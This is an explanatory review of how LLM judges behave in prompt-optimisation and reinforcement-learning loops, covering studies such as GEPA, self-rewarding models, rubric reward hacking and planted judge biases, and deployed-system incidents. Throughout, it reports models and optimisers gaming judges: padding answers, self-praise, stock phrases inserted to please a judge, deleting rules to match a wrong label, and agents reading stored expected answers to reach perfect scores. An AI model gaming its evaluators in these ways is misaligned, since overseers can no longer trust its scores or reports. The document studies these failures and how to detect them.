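Kim compared the outputs with the correct tables only after the loop had finished, using a deterministic measure called TEDS. TEDS treats each table's HTML as a tree of rows and cells and calculates how much editing would turn one tree into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

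On FinTabNet, the average score fell from 0.792 for the first output to 0.772 for the last. The loop made 41.6% of the tables worse and 23.9% better, and 11.8% lost more than 0.10. On OmniDocBench, the average hardly changed because losses and gains cancelled out, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed that 25.7% of the tables got worse and 20.6% got better.

For many tables, one of the eight versions was better than the first output, so a good judge could have made the loop worthwhile. Kim's figures below are the average changes in TEDS, relative to the first output, for different ways of choosing a version.

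| Which output to keep | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 0 | 0 |
| The last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| One at random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| The judge's favourite, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| The judge's favourite, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| The best according to TEDS | +0.019 | +0.026 |

The output the judge scored highest beat a random choice on both datasets only when ties went to the earliest version. On FinTabNet, quality tended to fall from round to round, so favouring early versions works well even if the scores are meaningless. The result there was statistically indistinguishable from one with uninformative scores. The judge gave the same score to 49% of pairs of differing outputs on FinTabNet and 38% on OmniDocBench. Judges from the GPT and Claude families did no better than chance on the smaller samples Kim gave them, and comparing outputs in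 pairs didn't help either.

Kim also tried accepting a revision only if it beat the current version by a set margin. A margin of 20 points gained 0.012 on OmniDocBench, but Kim picked that margin after seeing the results. On FinTabNet, no margin improved on the first output, and the margins that avoided a loss did so by rejecting every revision.

### Bad advice or needless rewriting?

Kim tested whether the judge's comments caused the damage by running the FinTabNet loop again without them, giving the generator its previous output and a general request to improve it. On the 99 tables that both runs completed, the average loss was almost the same with and without the comments, differing by 0.0001.

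A likelier cause is that a model given an open-ended instruction to improve a table rewrites parts that were already right. For example, the correct FinTabNet tables put section labels in an ordinary first-column cell, but the generator tended to turn them into headings that span the whole table. In some cases the judge had asked for this change, while other tables got worse without any specific comment from the judge. The wide headings often fit general HTML practice better, so part of the measured loss comes from a difference in conventions. Kim didn't ask people which version they would rather use.

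To test whether needless rewriting was the problem, Kim started two new runs from the same first outputs, both without the judge's comments. In one, an extra instruction told the generator to keep the existing HTML unless the picture clearly showed a mistake. On FinTabNet, this reduced the number of tables that lost more than 0.10 from 17 to 4. On OmniDocBench, the number fell from 6 to 2, which could be chance. The instruction did not improve average quality, and it did not reliably protect tables in an exploratory test that kept the judge's comments.

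The size of the average loss is uncertain. In the new FinTabNet run without comments or the extra instruction, the average fell by only 0.003, compared with 0.020 in the original loop. An average loss of 0.012 in a smaller experiment also disappeared when Kim repeated it, for reasons he could not establish. So the control on 99 tables is good evidence that the comments did not cause the original loss, but it doesn't rule out harm from them in other runs. The evidence that open-ended rewriting can badly damage individual tables is stronger.

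The loop may still be useful for a weak generator. In a trial with five other generators on 100 tables, one that started with low scores gained about 0.09, and one that started with high scores lost about 0.06. But without correct answers to compare against, a developer can't tell how much room for improvement there is.

### How much of the available gain a judge recovers

A judge can agree quite well with people overall and still be bad at choosing between versions. At the housing office, a long, confused letter will get a poor summary from almost any prompt. The judge and an experienced caseworker may therefore agree closely about which letters have poor summaries, even if the judge is bad at picking the better of two summaries of the same letter. The loop compares prompts on the same fifty letters, so the differences between letters cancel out and only the judge's ability to compare summaries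 of the same letter matters.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the two abilities separately. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts, and Landesberg compared its choices with existing reference scores. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. To express what this means for selection, Landesberg used a recovery rate,

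$$\frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}.$$

The judge recovered 21% of the available gain. It picked the best of the four answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Ties were a large part of the problem, as they were for Kim's judge. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about twenty different values, and it gave equal scores to two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. If four answers have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a judge that scores them all the same has to pick one at random, and the expected quality of that pick is 0.74.

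Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both figures. With four answers and limited compute, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. Direct comparison is worth trying, but a developer has to test it on the number of answers the loop will produce.

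Recovery also depends heavily on the judge. Across five judges tested on the same 500 prompts, it ranged from 19% with Llama 3.3 70B to 69% with GPT-5.2. The choice of test answers can also make a weak judge look better than it is. Including the deliberately bad answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating close candidates.

One trial was closer to an ordinary development loop because all the candidates for each prompt came from the same model. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The trial had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure means little. Landesberg's experiments also cover just one round of selection, before an optimiser could exploit the judge.

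### When the evidence lies outside the text

Even the best judge is limited by the information it receives. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent edited a website to get more people to sign up. A simulation of users determined the number of sign-ups from features such as page size, text length and the number of steps. The agent had no access to the simulation. It worked in rounds of six changes. The experiment compared three ways of deciding which changes to keep, with three repetitions of each.

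The agent reported an improvement after all 54 changes, but 56% of them left sign-ups unchanged or lower. When changes were kept or rejected based on the agent's own report, the loop kept all of them. Sign-ups rose from 33 to an average peak of 95 and then fell to 77 as later changes undid earlier gains.

In the second arrangement, a stronger model read all the files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. It was instructed to demand evidence and reject by default. It did better, finishing at 87 sign-ups, but 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. For instance, it approved a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean design, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the additions made the page heavier.

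In the third arrangement, the loop kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose, and it finished at 113. By definition it couldn't accept a harmful change, so its result mainly shows how far the other two fell short. The result was similar, at 110, when the agent learned only whether the loop had accepted its change and didn't see the sign-up figures. The benefit seems to have come mostly from the decision to accept or reject each change, not from more detailed feedback.

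Park and Choi then set a task with five requirements that anyone could check by reading the page, such as a form with an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same strong judge now accepted no useless changes. The agent's own reports still did not help, and half of the changes accepted on the basis of those reports achieved nothing.

One objection is that the simulation follows a formula the researchers wrote, so sensible advice about web design will fail if it doesn't fit the formula. Real visitors might have liked the banner. The simulation also rewarded the agent for removing email verification. The judge had rejected that change because it would let in unverified sign-ups, and its verdict was probably closer to what a business wants. The pilot is small and uses only one agent model, but the contrast between the two tasks is convincing. A judge also can't tell from a summary alone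 whether it helps a caseworker act in time, because that depends partly on the office.

### Prompt optimisers that work

Loops can produce large gains without training a model when their feedback is informative. The best-known recent example is the prompt optimiser GEPA. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested it on six tasks, including competition mathematics, questions that require several searches, and instruction following.

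GEPA splits the training cases into a feedback set and a validation set. In each round it runs an existing prompt on a few feedback cases and records what happened, including the model's reasoning and any messages from the scoring program. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and edits the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same few cases, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on the whole validation set. At the end it returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

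GEPA records which prompts do best on each validation case and picks the next prompt to revise from among them, so it doesn't always revise the one with the best overall score. At the housing office, one prompt might be best at finding court dates and another at understanding handwritten letters. GEPA could develop both and later combine their strengths.

With the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA outperformed a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average and by up to 20%, using up to 35 times fewer trial runs. It also gained more than twice as much as the previous leading prompt optimiser, MIPROv2. The optimised prompts contain recognisable lessons. For one task, the initial prompt was a single-line request for a search query. The final prompt included guidance to use the second search to find what the first had missed, such as the population of a whole region when the first result covered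 only one parish.

Explanations of failures seem to matter more than scores alone. *MAGE* (2026) compared several optimisers and found that OPRO, which receives past prompts and their scores but no such explanations, never improved on its starting accuracy of 62.4%. Reflection on actual failures was the most important part of the methods that worked. When data was scarce, though, the basic set-up, such as whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, mattered more than the choice of optimiser.

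Kim's judge also supplied explanations, but they didn't help because they were guesses made without the correct table. A scoring program's message, such as a compiler error, is by contrast reliably connected to a real fault.

### Lessons that are too specific

An optimiser that learns from particular failures can also memorise them. *MAGE* found that GEPA overfits when the training set is small, so its prompts fit the training cases better than new ones. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), for example, GEPA expanded an agent's prompt from 5 lines to 195 and filled it with lessons for named test tasks. One lesson listed phrases that the checking program searches for in the output of a statistics package. The check was deterministic, but the output can contain those phrases even if the analysis is wrong.

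A held-out set, which the optimiser never sees, can reveal such overfitting. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to improve a prompt for verifying citations and reports its results on a separate test set. It also requires the optimiser to describe failures in general terms, without copying details of the dataset into the prompt. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) hides the validation cases from the model that writes the edits.

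When validation scores pick the winner, the winning score tends to overstate performance because it partly reflects luck (the winner's curse), even if the validation cases are hidden. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) warns of this for small validation sets, so a developer needs a third set for the final result. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) recommends the same separation for research reviews, with the optimiser's score used only for tuning and accuracy measured on held-out records.

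Optimisers also waste many attempts. In *Visible but Not Avoided* (Chen, Chen and Vong, 2026), three open models tried to improve an agent by choosing from a list of 40 edits. They could see which edits had already failed, yet between 28% and 63% of their valid proposals repeated a combination that the loop had already tested. Telling the models plainly, in one sentence, that the loop had tried and rejected those edits lowered the repeat rate by 16 percentage points. The scores in this experiment were fixed, so repeats only wasted time. With a noisy judge, a bad edit that is proposed often enough will eventually score well by chance and be accepted.

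All these loops depend on feedback that nobody has tampered with. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that prompt optimisers were more sensitive to tampered feedback than to tampered inputs.

GEPA can also run on a judge's score, and can then learn what the judge scores highly, as Wahi reports from production systems. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) studies this kind of reward hacking with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and checks how often the prompt or the model's reasoning openly describes the hack.

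## Experiments that train models on a judge's scores

Unlike prompt optimisers such as GEPA, reinforcement learning on a judge's scores changes the model's weights, so any behaviour the judge wrongly rewards stays in the model after the judge is no longer used.

### How a score changes the weights

One common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, often 16, and the judge scores every answer. Each score $R_i$ then becomes an advantage,

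$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the average score in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the housing office trains its generator this way, and the generator writes four summaries of one letter, with true qualities of 7, 6, 6 and 5. The judge gives the third summary two extra points for including a specific date, but the date is wrong. The scores are then 7, 6, 8 and 5, and the advantages are 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 and −1.34, so training most strongly reinforces the summary with the wrong date.

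Dividing by $s$ can magnify a small bias. If all four summaries are equally good and the judge gives one an extra half point for its date, that summary's advantage is 1.73, the same as it would be with five extra points. As the model's answers become closer in quality, the judge's preferences can account for more of the differences in score.

Other methods use the verdicts less directly. Constitutional AI uses them to train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only pairs of answers with a winner chosen by the judge, and trains the model to make each winner more likely relative to the loser. The judge's bias then affects training through its choice of winners.

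### How far a model can follow a proxy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens when such training continues for a long time. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion weights replaced the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which Gao and colleagues used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores, which served as the proxy, and used the large model's score as the reference.

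The proxy score kept climbing, while the reference score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the reference score $R$ as a function of $d$, the distance between the optimised model and the original. (More exactly, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the outputs have changed.) For picking the best of $n$ answers, and for reinforcement learning, the curves were

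$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it erodes, and both can differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

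Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak reference score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its reference score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Penalising that distance, a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the reference score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

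If the proxy reward model's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the reference score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops improving the answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a similar rise and fall for DPO, which has no separate reward model.

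### Models that train on their own verdicts

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model both to write answers and to judge them. They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to mark an answer out of five. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and marked each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average marks formed a pair for DPO training. In a second round, the improved model wrote and marked new answers in the same way.

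The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before the self-rewarding rounds to 15.4% after the first and 20.4% after the second. GPT-4 picked the winners, so these rates don't establish how much people would have preferred the new answers. The model's scores for answers also agreed more closely with human rankings. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the method mostly helps a model use its existing knowledge. They expected the gains to level off eventually.

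A follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, adds a third role in which the model evaluates its own judgments, so that training directly improves its judging. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this role was added because a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking. The method also counteracts the judge's preference for long answers.

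But a judge that changes during training can also get worse. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of self-rewarding on a safety task with four smaller models, using GPT-5 for the reference score. Three models improved, including Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 89.9% to 92.2%. The fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, although nobody had tampered with its training data.

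To find out why, Zhu and colleagues changed some of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts on its own answers. The unaltered verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. When they corrected some of the wrong verdicts, the model finished at 95.6%. When they lowered the initial agreement to 80.6%, the model gained only 0.3 points over three rounds of training, and at 72.1% it lost 13.3 points. Llama-3.2-3B had started at 71.8% agreement. The threshold differs between models and tasks, so these figures don't give a safe level for other loops.

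In another test, Zhu and colleagues gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B the same faulty first round of training, starting both at 72.1% agreement. The judge then changed along with the writer in one copy and stayed frozen in the other. Over the next two rounds, agreement fell a further 12.8 points in the first copy but only 0.1 in the second, so most of the later damage came from the judge's decline. This is compatible with the case for Meta-Rewarding, because continued training could help a judge whose verdicts are mostly right and harm one whose verdicts are too often wrong.

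Zhu and colleagues also tried limiting the weight changes that would most affect the model's verdicts. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's final score from 45.4% to 84.4% and lowered the three stronger models' scores by at most 0.3 points. Llama-3.2-3B would still have scored higher without self-rewarding.

### Weak and strong judges with the same rubric

In rubric-based training, each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much the judge's accuracy matters. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on medical or scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the answers against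 the same rubrics, but the panel's scores did not affect the training.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

| Judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) |
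|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria. The exploitation rate covers only new credits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a judge's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of its errors during training. Using a larger generator, with 14 or 32 billion weights, didn't help, as the exploitation rate still rose by about 25 points under the weak judge.

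Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept almost all of its gain.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made much the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. At the housing office, a judge making this mistake might credit a summary with "states what the writer wants and by when" even though it gives no date. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. A stronger judge may therefore have fewer weaknesses, but still some that an optimiser can find.

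Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They put the rubric into the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without the rubric. As the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted, this likelihood approaches the likelihood with the rubric. The difference between the two followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak. GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't indicate when to stop training.

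### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly will ignore faults that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on the seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. It also made the answers 2.8 times as long.

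About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The instructions for writing rubrics can produce this imbalance. For example, the instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) give an essential point a weight of 5 and a pitfall only −1 or −2. Listing what a good answer contains is also easier than listing every way an answer can mislead.

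Even when the panel judged without the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues told it to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This is sensible for medicine, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers, and other readers might care more about completeness. The study also can't isolate the rubric's imbalance as the cause, because it didn't include a model trained on a better-balanced rubric.

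*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such gaps before training begins. One model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious fault, a second confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia got full marks under the original rubric. Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubrics. The models can only repair faults they recognise, so the rubrics would still miss errors that come from a misconception all the models share.

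### Planted biases

With an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell which bias a model has exploited. Wang and colleagues, whose division of a score into quality, bias and noise appeared earlier, solved this by adding a known bias. One judge gave a normal rubric score, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The features were certain words, a set format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two datasets, one of instruction-following tasks and one of medical questions.

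The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the set format in the medical task. Wang and colleagues suspect these features were too rare for the model to discover in time.

Hacking started between step 68, for blessings in medical answers, and step 478, for self-praise in the instruction task. It tended to start earlier when the feature was already common in good answers, because training for quality then made the feature more frequent too. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, which delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. A developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have missed the start of hacking in both self-praise runs.

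Once the model discovered a bias, it usually exploited it quickly. In every run but one, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The exception was the set format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Some of the resulting models performed worse than before training. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Scores on some general chat tests declined little, perhaps because the judges used in those tests also gave higher scores for the habits the model had learned.

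Wang and colleagues then built an agent to find when the hacking had begun. It could read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. In six runs, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined the model's reasoning one step at a time, each missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent did better mainly because it could compare answers from early and late in training. But since it already had the later answers when it dated the hacking, its accuracy doesn't show that it could give early warning during a live run.

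### Removing criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. They noticed that many criteria, such as "well-organized", appear in the rubrics for many prompts. A model that learns to start every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy such a criterion for all of those prompts, whatever the answers contain. Their method removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

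GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward, and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the reference score. Every 20 steps, both judges scored the model's answers to held-out test questions. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%.

The table gives averages for steps 400 to 600. The gap is the proxy score minus the reference score, in percentage points. Each cell lists the results with no dropout, 30% dropout and 50% dropout.

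| Test and model size | Proxy–reference gap | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 40.3 / 38.7 / 38.4 | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 46.9 / 43.2 / 44.4 | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 50.0 / 50.7 / 52.5 | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 37.2 / 29.9 / 29.5 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 46.6 / 40.1 / 43.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
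| Science, 1.7 billion | 48.1 / 45.2 / 43.9 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the gap in every case except for the smallest model on medical questions, where the gap grew slightly. The largest reduction was 7.7 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences and the choice between 30% and 50% dropout are uncertain.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the 8-billion-weight model's reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have kept the score at 67.5%, ten points above the later average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when there are too few reference scores to find the peak.

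The method works less well when criteria repeat each other. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which further improved the reference score at every model size.

### What diverging curves can prove

Yang and colleagues take the opposite movement of the two scores as their evidence of hacking, because a fixed bias can't produce it. Let $Q(t)$ be the average quality of the answers at training step $t$. If the training judge always adds $b_1$ points and the reference judge always adds $b_2$, their scores are

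$$P(t) = Q(t) + b_1, \qquad R(t) = Q(t) + b_2.$$

Between any two steps, both scores change by the same amount as $Q$, so they rise and fall together. The gap between them stays at $b_1 - b_2$. If one score rises while the other falls, at least one judge's average error must have changed.

The argument applies only to a bias that adds the same number of points to every answer. It doesn't apply to a steady preference for long answers, which adds more points as answers get longer. A growing gap between the two judges' scores is also weaker evidence of hacking than scores that move in opposite directions. If the reference judge gives every answer half as many points as the training judge does, an improvement could raise the training judge's score from 40 to 60 and the reference judge's from 20 to 30. The gap would grow by 10 points without any hacking.

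Opposite movement in the two judges' scores also doesn't show which judge has gone wrong. Claude, the reference judge, might have underrated good answers because of their new style. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but have other evidence against it. By the end of training, the model without dropout was filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit. This looks much more like the model exploiting the training judge than Claude scoring unfairly.

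In all these experiments, the main reference is another model. Gao and colleagues showed that optimising against a small reward model's scores eventually lowers the score given by a large one. They did not show that people would agree with the large model, and they list this as their main limitation.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts using macro-F1, which combines accuracy on passes and failures and has a maximum of 100. The panel's members scored 79 to 81, which is about how well human experts agree with one another. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80, as did the panel's unanimous rejections. The expert labels therefore give little reason to assume that the panel is right when it rejects a credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, since it scored only 74 to 76 and HealthBench showed a similar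 decline.

The experts had also marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the models trained in the study. The panel could be less accurate on answers from models trained to score well with a judge. It could also miss the same faults as the training judge, in which case both scores would rise while quality fell. A reference from another model family reduces the risk of preference leakage, but people would still need to mark answers from late in training to test whether the panel can still identify good ones.

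### Weighting and anchoring the feedback

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback*, reduce the influence of uncertain verdicts. One model writes questions, checks that they are valid, answers them and judges the answers. The weight of each training example is

$$w = v \times c_V \times c_J,$$

with a minimum of 0.1. Here $v$ is the quality score for the question, and $c_V$ and $c_J$ measure the model's confidence when it checks the question and judges the answer. The method estimates confidence from how strongly the model favours particular words as it writes its verdict.

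On ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen2.5-3B's average rose from 54.6% to 62.5%, compared with about 60% for the best of three other self-training methods. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 82.1% to 86.8%, compared with 83.7% for the best alternative. The smallest model's reported increase, from 46.6% to 86.5%, is so large that a fault in the test seems more likely than a real gain, which is reason for some caution about the other results too.

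Confidence may also have played a smaller part than the name suggests. The formula compares the model's uncertainty with the maximum possible over its whole vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 word pieces, a judge evenly split between "correct" and "incorrect" still has a confidence of about 0.94 for that word. Confidence weighting of any kind also cannot catch a mistake the model makes confidently.

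On programming tasks, a rival method that checks answers by running the code did slightly better for two of the four models. Automatic checks, where they exist, can also replace the judge for part of a rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks each criterion as either checkable by a program or dependent on a judge.

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, judges its own open-ended answers and uses tasks with checkable results to anchor its judging. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that Kimi K2's training uses explicit criteria for success and tool use. Checkable tasks could counter the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw in self-trained judges, because wrong verdicts on those tasks can be detected. They help with open-ended tasks only to the extent that better judging carries over. The external checks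 must also be sound. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains a critic and an agent on the same external reward, warns that both can pick up that reward's bias.

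## Reports from deployed systems and AI laboratories

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what to look for and had a reference score to compare with the judge's. A company that runs a loop on its own work often has no such score, and may find a fault only because somebody happens to look. Wahi gives a detailed account of what turned up in one such system, PROCTOR, in which the Critic diagnoses failures and the Teacher grades edits to the prompt.

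Wahi ran optimisation loops for several months in 2026, with about fifty iterations in total, on ten suites of 9 to 100 test cases each. Nine suites came from legal and commercial document review and one from code assessment. One kind of loop improves an agent that reviews contracts. Another rewrites the prompt of a judge that rates code from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. Wahi describes eleven ways the scores went wrong, several of which involve no mistake by the judge.

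### A rubric that vanished

In an early version of the code-rating loop, the optimiser proposed a prompt that replaced the rubric with a placeholder. With no rubric, the judge wrote unstructured prose without ratings. The program that collected the ratings treated this as an error and silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The loop measured progress by mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings. That average fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the prompt without the rubric.

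For example, suppose engineers rate five programs 2, 3, 3, 4 and 2, and the judge rates them 4, 4, 5, 5 and 3. The judge is off by 1.4 points on average, while someone who gave every program a 3 without reading the code would be off by only 0.6. The judge's ratings still contain some information, since the engineers' favourite is among its top two, but mean absolute error doesn't measure how well the judge ranks the programs.

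The original judge's error of 0.96 was already slightly worse than that of a constant rating of 3. A quick test of the constant rating would have shown that the measure was unsuitable before an optimiser exploited it.

Wahi gives two accounts of how the problem was found. According to the description of the incident, only a human audit found it, but the paper also counts it among the edits that automatic checks stopped.

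### A wrong label

For each contract clause, a human reviewer had recorded whether it broke the policy, which words were at fault, and why. A program then turned these records into labels by looking for a particular piece of text. When it didn't find that text, it labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation.

One agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction, but the program labelled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, and the judge counted this as a false alarm because it contradicted the label. To remove the false alarm, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

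Neither a better judge nor a panel of judges would have caught the problem, because every judge would have received the same label. A held-out set labelled by the same program would not have revealed it either. But a person reading the edit could have caught it by asking why a contract reviewer should stop checking for tax clauses.

### Better wording, same reasoning

Some of the contract suites also score the agent's explanation, which a judge compares with the human reviewer's. This judge was strict about wording. In one case, the agent and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a services agreement but gave different reasons. The judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a stock phrase.

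The optimiser found this preference on its own and changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of the judge's favoured terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but according to Wahi, the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses than before. The 23.1% was probably too low because the judge had been failing sound explanations, and the 80.0% is also a poor measure of reasoning.

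According to Wahi, held-out cases detect gross instances of this kind of drift. They should detect an optimiser that memorises its training cases, but they are much less useful here because, if the same judge marks them, the fixed passage will raise their scores too. A better test is a measure that doesn't depend on the wording the judge prefers, such as how often the agent identifies the clauses that reviewers had marked as faulty.

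### A perfect score as a warning

In some early runs, the agents under test could access stored copies of the expected answers. On one contract-analysis suite, an agent passed all 47 tests with that access but only 32 (68.1%) without it. Five other suites also had reported pass rates of 100%, but their true rates were between 35.3% and 88.9%.

A mistake in how one of the 47 cases was written exposed the problem. The case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introductory paragraph as a fatal violation. No sensible reading of the contract supports that answer, so an honest agent could pass at most 46 cases.

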